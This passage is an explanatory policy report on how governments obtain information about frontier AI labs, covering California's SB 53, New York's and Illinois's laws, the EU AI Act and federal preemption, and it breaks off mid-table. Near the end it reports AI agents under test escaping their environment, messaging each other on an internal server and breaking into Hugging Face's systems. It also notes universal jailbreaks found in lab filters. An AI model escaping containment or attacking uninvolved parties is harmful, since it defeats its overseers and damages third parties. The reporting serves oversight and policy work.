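# How Democratic Governments Learn About and Influence Frontier AI Labs

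## What governments need to know about frontier AI, and why developers know more

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. Only a few companies train such models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They are usually called frontier developers or, more loosely, labs. A lab produces a very large file of numbers, called the model's weights, and anyone with a copy and enough computer chips can run the model. Governments are interested because the abilities that make a model useful can also make it dangerous. For example, a model that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair the software and the people who want to break into it.

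Most of what anyone knows about these models comes from the companies that build them. According to *Research and Development*, a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly survey of AI, industry produced over 90% of the notable models of 2025, and the most capable models are now the least transparent. Developers no longer disclose the training code, parameter count, dataset size or training time for several of the largest models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

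### What happens before release

A model goes through roughly four stages. In training, the developer trains the model on an enormous amount of text and other data, then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Internal deployment usually comes next, when the developer's staff use the model before or without a public release. The company may then release the model to others. After release, the company keeps changing the model through more training, new tools or more computing power per answer.

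In practice, the boundaries between the stages are unclear. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a company can go from experimenting with a model to relying on it every day without any moment that clearly counts as deployment. Meanwhile, staff may retrain the model on the company's own code, connect it to other systems and make variants of it.

A government that monitors only released products therefore learns about a model late. Kwon and Casper explain that outsiders can learn about a released product without the company's cooperation, because users report problems, researchers probe it and journalists write about it, but they have no such sources for an internal model. They contrast this lack of information with nuclear plants, where US inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and with drug companies, which must submit trial protocols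 to the regulator before testing starts. An internal model may also differ from the released one. Labs often give their researchers "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and an internal system may have permission to change company code or start training runs.

In September 2026, Anthropic released figures on how it uses its model Claude in AI research and development. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "led" 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that the AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises. Around 30,000 AI agents, programs in which a model carries out tasks by itself, were running on the company's most-used internal platform at any given time. Claude did not yet work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. Nobody could have found these numbers by testing the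 released product. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies.

The company took these measurements itself and chose to publish them, and other labs make different choices about what to publish. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI said more than half of the successful tasks that took its agents four to eight hours still needed a human to step in at least once. An official with both companies' figures would not be able to tell from them which company was further along. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence on automated AI research depends almost fully on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

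A long self-assessment does not settle much either. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One reason was a staff survey on model use, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

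### Who holds what

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) sorts the information that labs hold about their internal models into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. A government's list would differ slightly because governments also care about theft and accidents.

| Kind of information | What the lab holds | What an outsider can learn without the lab's help |
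|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Test results from training onward, including for models that nobody outside has seen | A good deal after release, by testing; next to nothing before |
| Safeguards (refusals, filters, monitoring) | The design, and the results of the lab's own attempts to defeat it | Whether a given attack works on the released product |
| Security of the weights | Who can copy the file and what would stop a thief | Very little, though an intelligence agency may know who is trying to steal it |
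| Incidents | Logs of what the model did and when staff noticed | The damage, if it reaches anyone outside |
| Internal deployment | The model's tasks and permissions, and how long it runs without a human | Next to nothing |
| AI's share of AI research | Code records, staff surveys, counts of agents | Whatever the company publishes |

Governments also know some things that developers don't. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a policy paper addressed to Washington, lists federal resources that no company can replicate, such as classified intelligence and expertise in defence against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A lab can measure how well its model answers questions about pathogens, but judging which answers would help a real attacker may require access to secret threat assessments.

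There is some evidence that combining the two works. Anthropic and OpenAI gave non-public versions of their classifiers (the filters that detect dangerous requests) to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Charnock and colleagues report that the government testers found several ways round the filters, including "universal jailbreaks", and that the companies used the findings to strengthen the filters.

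### Being informed and having influence

Suppose a government team tests a model a week before launch and finds that it could help an amateur shut down a water plant. If no law lets anyone delay the launch, the company decides whether to fix the problem. Now suppose a minister can ban any model but never sees a test result. The minister is about as likely to ban a harmless model as a dangerous one.

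Actual proposals fall between these. OpenAI's would require a government evaluation of the most capable models before public release, but the evaluators could only recommend changes, not approve or block the release. If they missed a statutory deadline, the company could launch anyway. The company would have to publish the findings and its response, but any influence on it would be indirect, through customers, the press or a later law.

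The US government has also influenced AI developers without a guaranteed way to learn about their models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. It also describes a voluntary federal review of new models.

### Which part of the government knows

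Voters can remove a democratic government in competitive elections, and an independent legislature, courts and press can check it. An authoritarian government faces no such elections or independent checks. Democratic checks work only if the people responsible for them are informed, and when a lab tells one part of a democratic state something, the other parts don't automatically learn it.

The executive (a president or prime minister and the departments under them) commands the intelligence agencies and issues orders. A regulator applies a particular law and often must keep what it learns confidential. The legislature writes the laws and can question both, but it has to know what to ask. Courts see what the parties to a case bring them. The public learns what these bodies or the company choose or are required to publish.

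California's frontier AI law of 2025, SB 53, requires large developers to send the state confidential quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. By Kwon and Casper's account of the statute, the state's Office of Emergency Services or its Attorney General may, but need not, pass reports on to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The law's requirement for public reports depends on a model being released to outsiders. A California legislator about to vote on an AI bill could therefore know less about a lab's internal models than an emergency services official does, without anyone breaking the law.

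At the federal level, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology access to major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing.

### Counting computation

A law on frontier models has to say which models it covers. Legislators have usually picked the amount of computation that went into training, in FLOP, or floating-point operations: single additions or multiplications of numbers. For the most common model designs a rule of thumb gives the total:

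training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters (the numbers in the weights file) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens takes 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3.3 × 10¹³), or about 10²⁶, operations. California's law sets its threshold at that level, and the EU's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵.

Thresholds based on training compute are attractive mostly for practical reasons. A developer can work out how much compute a model will use before training starts, when there is no model yet to test. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms.

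A model's training compute leaves out nearly everything that happens after training. Charnock and colleagues note that a model that spends more computation on each answer can perform far better than its training compute suggests. A small model can also learn from the outputs of a large one and gain much of its ability with little training compute of its own. Better training methods produce the same ability from fewer operations, so a fixed compute threshold corresponds to more capable models over time. Training compute also doesn't show whether the model runs in a sandbox or has unrestricted access to the company's servers.

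The largest labs have stopped disclosing N and D, among other figures, so officials cannot do the calculation above for the models that matter most. Kwon and Casper argue that regulators need facts such as training computation to establish that a company falls under the law, but cannot compel the company to disclose those facts until they have established that it does. Their clearest example is a US Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and weights, though the department would first have to know which developers to ask. New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, eases the problem by requiring companies to register, which identifies the companies but not the systems they run internally.

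One alternative is to regulate models based on what they can do. OpenAI has called for "capability-based" national regulation. This approach avoids the faults of the FLOP count but brings back the problem the count was meant to solve, because someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether the rule applies, and at first only the lab has access to it.

### From the 2023 commitments to 2026

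In July 2023, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made voluntary commitments to the White House to test their models before release, partly with outside experts, protect unreleased weights, and share information about risks. On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report on their largest training runs, among other things. President Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025. The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and California and New York enacted their laws by the end of that year. In June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary review of new models for cyber risk, and by early July his administration had also made Anthropic suspend the model mentioned above. The same month, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a startup, and OpenAI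 then paused some of its training, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is also voluntary, followed in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says the accord advocated steps similar to his own company's decision to let outside evaluators work inside it.

### The case for involvement, and the case against

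Dario Amodei makes the argument from public risk even though, as Anthropic's chief executive, he has something to lose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warns of loss of control over AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption, and says that commercial competition can make all of these worse. He wants capabilities to advance more slowly so that prevention can keep up. One step of his plan is for democratic governments and industry to govern the pace together. His November sequel sketches possible legislation whose principles include required risk assessments, testing and audits.

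Anthropic's own history is one reason not to leave this to the companies. In 2023 it promised to halt work that might be dangerous. In 2026 it loosened that promise and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026). A rule that binds every competitor does not disadvantage the companies that follow it the way a voluntary promise can.

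The security argument is that governments have secret intelligence that developers lack, and are responsible for defending the networks that a capable model might attack. The legitimacy argument does not depend on any particular danger. OpenAI says that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group" and belong in democratic processes.

A more modest argument is that governments should gather evidence first. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's SB 53, describes an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting may leave society exposed. On this view, the purpose of a law like SB 53 is to produce evidence that later laws can be based on.

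Opponents of disclosure worry that details of how a lab uses its models could leak, exposing trade secrets or helping an adversary evade the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues, who favour disclosure, add that news of a large shift of computing power to internal use could push competitors to speed up. They propose publishing summaries and giving the sensitive parts to regulators in confidence. But the government would then hold the secrets, and the Congressional Research Service warns that concentrating model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could attract attackers.

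The objection about delay is older. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called in 2023 for a pause of at least six months, critics replied that stopping would hinder innovation and give an advantage to whoever continued. Anthropic partly agrees, writing that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". Trump has gone further, dismissing fears about AI's risks as "a hoax" and rejecting new rules, while OpenAI's Sam Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang have argued that companies will pace the technology safely by themselves, as Ghaffary reports. The objection is strong against a pause or a compulsory wait before release, but it is hard to see how a quarterly report to a state office would make any company lose its lead.

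Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers the officials who are supposed to oversee it, or uses regulation to keep smaller competitors out. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of this. Narrow rules that cover only the largest labs, which OpenAI also wants, address the concern about smaller competitors. They do less to keep labs from steering officials, because the labs hold much of the expertise that regulators need and few people have it. The Carnegie report's credits give some sense of how few, since they show that one contributor has since moved to Anthropic, another to OpenAI and another to California's Office of Emergency Services.

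Some people fear that the executive could abuse its power. Officials who can see unreleased models and order them off the market could favour a friendly company, punish a critical one, or keep a capability for the state's own use, and secrecy would make any of this hard to detect. The executive has an incentive to do so because it wants to use the most advanced models itself. Three days after Trump signed the order on reviewing new models, he issued a memorandum directing the security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced ones "broadly available to national security professionals".

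## What the law requires developers to disclose

A disclosure law requires a developer to record certain information and give it to the public or an authority without being asked, but it does not let anyone stop a model. Three American states have passed such laws for frontier models, and so has the European Union. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day, but its duties on frameworks and audits don't begin until 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

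New York and Illinois took most of their wording from California, so California's compromises matter beyond the state. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, and convened a working group to reconsider the state's approach. The state Senate then passed SB 53 by 37 votes to none, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). A California Legislature analysis shows that amendments cut the bill's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public disclosures, leaving only confidential summaries for the state.

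### Which developers the laws cover

All three state laws apply to foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 counts both integer and floating-point operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer".

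The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", whose gross revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. A small lab therefore counts as large if it belongs to a big technology group. Investment and training spending don't count toward the threshold, so an independent startup that has raised billions but sells nothing is exempt from these duties.

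Officials still need a way to find out which companies the law covers. For this, California so far requires only that its Department of Technology recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions, and consider whether outsiders can verify who falls under them. New York and Illinois require large developers to identify themselves. New York bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services (New York State Senate, 2026). The statement must name, among other things, everyone who owns 5% or more of a privately held lab. A developer that doesn't file faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day. Illinois has nearly the same rule.

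### What goes on the website

A large developer's main public document is its frontier AI framework, a written account of how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The term has a narrow meaning in these laws. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

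- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 lists ten topics that the framework must cover. They include how the company sets its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what it does when a model reaches one, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased model weights. Another is how the company reviews its safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it "extensively internally". The Act does not define "extensively" or set any thresholds, but it requires the company to follow the framework it writes. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

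The second document is a transparency report, which every frontier developer, large or not, must publish by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A normal product page already has most of this. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under the framework. The system cards that labs already publish with new models satisfy the requirement if they contain all this information.

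SB 53 lets a developer redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law does not require any official to approve a redaction.

Some of New York's changes to this scheme may matter, though they look small. A framework there must describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. New York's office can also write regulations, including ones that expand what developers must report or publish. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no comparable power, so the main way to expand disclosure there is to pass another bill.

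The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the risk summaries to be machine-readable, which should make it easier to compare companies. The framework duty begins on January 1, 2028, but the transparency reports have no start date of their own and so apparently begin with the Act in 2027. For that year, a large developer in Illinois has to summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois doesn't yet require. This probably makes no difference in practice, because California already requires one.

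### The European rules

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training passes 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, regardless of the developer's revenue. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model reaches the threshold or it becomes clear that it will. The developer can argue that its model is not capable enough to pose systemic risk. The Commission publishes a list of the models it classifies as posing systemic risk.

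Article 53 applies to general-purpose models below that line as well. Their developers must publish a summary of the content they trained on and have a policy for respecting copyright. They must also keep technical documentation that the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, can ask to see. An annex to the Act requires this documentation to include the number of parameters and the computation used in training. The AI Office can therefore obtain figures that an American state official would have to guess. Article 54 requires developers based outside the EU to have a representative inside it who holds a copy of the documentation.

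For models with systemic risk, Article 55 also requires developers to evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. Most of the detail about documentation is in a voluntary Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Signatories give the AI Office a safety framework, plus a report on each model by the time it goes on the European market. They publish summaries of these documents only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A developer that doesn't sign has to find another way to show that it meets Article 55.

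California requires a company to publish its framework and to send the state a few confidential pages about internal use. The European Code nearly reverses this arrangement by giving the long documents to the regulator, and the public may learn less than it does under California's law.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, with Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
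| Applies from | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework from January 1, 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Training computation | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁵ for systemic-risk duties |
| Revenue for the full duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | No threshold |
| Published | Framework; transparency report for each release | Same, with a detailed framework | Same, with machine-readable risk summaries | Summary of training content; under the Code, summaries of framework and model report where necessary |
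| Given only to an authority | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports | Same, plus a disclosure statement | Same, plus a disclosure statement | Notice of reaching the threshold; technical documentation on request; under the Code, full framework and model reports |
| When | Transparency report by release; internal-use summaries every three months, or on a reasonable schedule that the developer chooses | Same, but the office must agree to a different schedule | Same, but the agency must agree to a different schedule | Notice within two weeks; model report by market release |
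| Who may read the internal-use summaries, or the EU's confidential files | Emergency Services staff with a specific need to know | Authorised staff of the office, and other government bodies if it forwards them | Staff of the emergency agency and the Attorney General with a specific need to know | AI Office and national authorities, under a duty of confidentiality |
| What the developer may redact in public versions | Trade secrets, and matters of cybersecurity, public safety, national security or other law | Same | Same | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken safeguards |
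| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### California's summaries of risk from internal use

Almost none of the disclosure requirements above apply to a model that the public never sees. Under SB 53, a company that keeps a model to itself hasn't "deployed" it, so it doesn't owe a transparency report. The confidential summaries make up for some of the missing disclosure.

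1. The developer's framework must describe how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. It has to include the risk that a model circumvents the mechanisms meant to oversee it.
2. The developer carries out the assessments that its framework promises. The Act leaves the method, and how often to use it, to the company.
3. Every three months, the developer sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of this kind. It may choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing.
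4. The summary goes through an online portal. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the web page for the portal, sits under the California Cybersecurity Integration Center. The same portal takes incident reports.
5. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so a journalist cannot obtain them with a records request.

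SB 53 requires the office to review developers' incident reports but doesn't require it to review the summaries. It also doesn't expressly give the office the right to demand the assessment behind a summary or to order a change. An official who reads something alarming could call the company, or tell the Attorney General if it looks like a violation.

It is also unclear who else could see the summary. According to AGORA's copy of the Act and Counsel Stack's copy of the codified section, officials may pass incident reports and employee reports to the Legislature and other bodies, but internal-use summaries are not on the list. The office might be able to share them under some general power, though a cautious lawyer might advise against it. The annual report that the office must send to the Legislature from January 2027 covers only incidents.

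New York's law fixes some of these problems. The state office that receives the summaries may forward them to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the Attorney General. Its annual report, due from 2028, may include anything the office considers relevant to frontier model safety, except trade secrets and security-sensitive details. The office must also agree before a developer departs from the three-month schedule. Illinois also requires agreement to any change in schedule, and it lets its Attorney General's staff read the summaries.

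None of the three laws specifies what the summaries must contain. "Any assessment" seems to mean that a company that made no assessment has nothing to summarise, though it might then have broken its own framework. And because the summaries concern catastrophic risk as the law defines it, a lab can leave out much of what it knows about its internal use of AI. For example, Anthropic would have to include its figure for the share of AI research that Claude leads only if it had treated that figure as part of an assessment of a risk such as a model evading control. A company that regards automated research as ordinary productivity could leave the figure out in good faith.

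### A worked example

Take a model with 500 billion active parameters and 40 trillion tokens of training data. (Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the rule of thumb from the previous section counts the active ones.) The estimate is:

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

This is 20% above the American threshold and twelve times the European one. Trained on 33 trillion tokens, the same model would use 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the American threshold. But later training counts too, so another 2 × 10²⁴ operations of reinforcement learning, about 2% of the original run, would bring the total to 1.01 × 10²⁶ and put the model over. An outsider who guesses at the parameters and tokens could easily place the model on the wrong side of the threshold.

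Now suppose the 40-trillion-token model belongs to a company with $2 billion in annual revenue, or to one with $200 million and no large affiliates. Each company either releases the model at once or uses it only in-house for six months. California's law gives these results:

| Duty under SB 53 | $2 billion, released at once | $2 billion, in-house for six months | $200 million, released at once | $200 million, in-house for six months |
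|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Basic transparency report | Yes | Only on release | Yes | Only on release |
| Published summaries of risk assessments | Yes | Only on release | No | No |
| Confidential summaries of risk from internal use | Yes, if staff use the model too | Yes, normally two in the period | No | No |
| Incident reports | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
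| No misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Civil penalty in the Act | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million per violation | None | None |

If the $2 billion company keeps the model in-house, the public can read the framework, which describes the company's general method, but may not learn that this particular model exists. The Office of Emergency Services would normally receive two summaries, which could be its only information about the model. If the company shares the model with outside evaluators during those months, it still does not have to publish a transparency report, because SB 53 does not count access mainly for developing or evaluating a model as deployment. Letting a few paying customers use the model would count.

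The $200 million company discloses nothing for six months unless an incident occurs. When it releases the model, which is exactly as capable as its rival's, the public gets the release date, the languages and the rest of the basic list, but no risk assessment. The penalty clause in SB 53 names only large frontier developers, so the smaller company faces no fine under the Act even if it ignores the duties it does have. New York's and Illinois's main penalty clauses have the same limit.

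The legislature included a revenue threshold in SB 53 for a reason suggested in the bill's findings, which is to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The compute threshold alone would spare most small companies that burden, so the revenue threshold matters for the unusual case of a small company at the frontier. In the findings, the legislature also acknowledges that smaller developers' models may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that this may require another law.

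In the EU, both companies would have the full systemic-risk duties once they release the model there. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That is $60 million for the larger company and €15 million for the smaller one, whose 3% would be only $6 million. The duties are less clear during the six months when the model stays in-house. Article 2 exempts research and development on a model before it goes on the market, but Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission once it knows that its model will reach the threshold. A company that plans a European release after the six months therefore probably has to notify the Commission before release, while one that never intends to release the model there may have no obligations.

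### How disclosure has worked so far

After a year of SB 53, outsiders can judge only its public disclosures. The state's first annual incident report, due in January 2027, will omit company names, and the internal-use summaries may never become public in any form. CalMatters (2025) reported the complaint about limited visibility soon after the law passed. Critics of the law also thought its definition of catastrophic risk was too narrow because it leaves out disinformation, discrimination and environmental harm. The law also doesn't cover the systems that governments use to profile people or decide who gets benefits.

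Labs' voluntary publications give some idea of how useful the mandatory documents can be. SB 53's findings say that the major developers already published frameworks before the law, but that not all reported consistently or sufficiently. METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report showed that even a long document from one of the more forthcoming companies can fall short. A disclosure statute does little about this kind of failure. SB 53 forbids "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption would probably cover a sincere conclusion based on a weak staff survey.

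Only the Attorney General can sue a company for the penalty. A $1 million fine is about four and a half hours' revenue for a company that brings in $2 billion a year. Several violations could add up, and losing customers and staff after a public lawsuit over safety might hurt a lab more than the fine would. Still, the fine is small enough that a company could treat it as a fee for keeping something quiet, at least once. New York and Illinois raise the limit to $3 million for later violations, or roughly thirteen hours' revenue for the same company.

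The fullest defence of the approach is the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report, by Ziosi, Singer and others, which calls it "trust but verify". Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check the claims. More than a year after Newsom signed the Act, the report still lists as unsettled which companies the law should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how officials should sort the information they receive about incidents. It also says that California needs to build its capacity for evaluation and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

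### Can developers write their own standards?

One objection to SB 53 is that developers assess themselves against standards they set. Each company decides which capabilities would be concerning, how to test for them, and what to do if it finds them. The state can penalise a company for breaking its own framework, but not for having a weak one, as long as the framework covers the ten topics.

This gives careful companies an incentive to weaken their promises. Suppose one lab writes that it will test every model for cyberattack skills before any employee uses it, and another writes that it will consider appropriate testing at suitable points. If both skip a test, the first has violated SB 53 and the second almost certainly hasn't. The first lab's lawyers may advise it to loosen the promise, which the law permits if the lab publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. Under that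 rule, a company could legally loosen its framework the way Anthropic loosened its promise to halt dangerous work.

The reply, made in the Carnegie report, is that disclosure now produces the evidence for better rules later. If legislators had required a fixed list of tests in 2023, labs might still be running those tests on models with quite different abilities. SB 53's findings make a similar case for transparency and say that more legislation may be needed.

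The reply depends on the evidence reaching the people who would write the later rules, in a form they can compare and check. The published documents meet this condition fairly well. Anyone can compare two frameworks, see which company commits to more, and notice when a commitment disappears. New York's requirement for detail and Illinois's machine-readable summaries should help, and the annual audits that Illinois requires from 2028 would test whether companies do what they wrote.

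The reply is much weaker for the confidential summaries. They contain evidence about the models that outsiders know least about, but California's law sends them to a few emergency officials without clearly allowing those officials to share them with the Legislature, so the evidence may never reach the people who make future policy. The secrecy has a purpose, since a detailed account of how a lab's internal safeguards can fail would help a thief or a foreign intelligence service. But an anonymised yearly digest for legislators, like the one SB 53 already requires for incidents, would avoid most of that danger.

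### The missing federal law

The United States briefly required AI developers to disclose information to the federal government. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government demand information from industry. Companies had to report if they were training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. The reports had to cover the training plans, who owned the model weights and how they were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make the model do harmful things. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

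In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made this reporting quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. The state laws have replaced some of what was lost, such as the published risk assessments, but not the early notice. Under the order, the federal government would have learned about a training run while the company was still planning it. The state laws require nothing comparable before a model exists. Without months of warning, officials have less time to arrange for expert testers or ask about security, and if they first learn of a model on release day, they can do little except read about it.

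Since then the administration has preferred voluntary arrangements. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, lists several bipartisan proposals in Congress for audits, incident reports, evaluations before deployment and ways to shut down a dangerous system. None had become law by late November 2026. Meanwhile, state laws serve as a substitute for federal law. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that California, New York and Illinois have created a de facto national standard, because the companies operate their models in those states as well as everywhere else. This works as long as the three laws resemble one another. If more states pass laws with their own definitions, companies will have a better case for a single federal rule.

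Congress could override, or preempt, state disclosure laws completely, making the federal rule the most that any government may demand of a developer. Or it could set a minimum and let states ask for more. Companies tend to prefer the first option because it means one set of paperwork. States that have already legislated prefer the second, since a weak federal law that preempted theirs would leave less disclosure than exists now. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. It also gives way where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal agency's contract with a developer, so a confidentiality clause in a defence contract might keep some information from the state.

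This argument now centers on the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), written by Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026), citing Politico, reports that Trahan has been reworking the bill so that it would preempt only state laws less stringent than itself. Her version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

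The November 2026 elections improved the bill's chances, but perhaps not enough for it to become law. Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Ending a Senate filibuster normally takes 60 votes, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Democrats can therefore pass the bill in the House without Republican votes, but they would need many Republicans to enact it over Trump's opposition. Even a minimum standard could be hard to apply, because a state law might be stricter than the federal one about internal use but looser about incidents. A court would then have to decide whether to compare the laws as a whole or clause by clause.

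The provision on AI that builds AI would cover a subject that current laws address only indirectly. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed a disclosure rule on the same subject in October. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the rule as a way to give Washington a closer look at AI's role in developing new models while a federal task force under Jay Clayton works out the government's relationship with the labs. Officials would learn little from any such rule without common definitions, because the figures that Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily published so far can't be compared.

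California seems ready to go beyond disclosure. On November 18, 2026, the state published recommendations for AI safety legislation that Varona (2026) describes as an attempt to close a federal oversight "gap". They include safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers, and ways for the state to respond in an emergency. State standards would address much of the complaint that developers write their own. They would also be stricter than most of what Congress is likely to pass, so whether they could take effect may depend on the kind of preemption in the final federal bill.

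## Incident reports and whistleblowers

A government can read a lab's framework to learn how the lab plans to manage its models. To learn that something has gone wrong, it usually depends on an incident report from the lab, and that report arrives only if each of these steps works:

1. Someone at the lab detects the event, through an automatic alert or by noticing something odd. This fails if nobody watches the place where the model runs.
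2. Staff classify it. An agent that breaks a server can look like an ordinary outage, and engineers may repair the server without asking why it broke.
3. Someone, often a lawyer, decides whether the law requires a report. A narrow definition can end the matter here even if everyone involved thinks the event was serious.
4. The lab sends the report. California asks only for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use.
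5. The authority reads the report and responds. It may have nobody who understands the report, or no power to ask for more.

If any of these fails, the government has to rely on the victim, the press or the lab's own employees.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, calls it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved company's systems from start to finish by themselves. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, with reduced safeguards, but most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report.

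| Date in 2026 | Event | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–26 | Agents in training leave each other messages on an internal server, and some reach the internet | An internal team, around May 26 |
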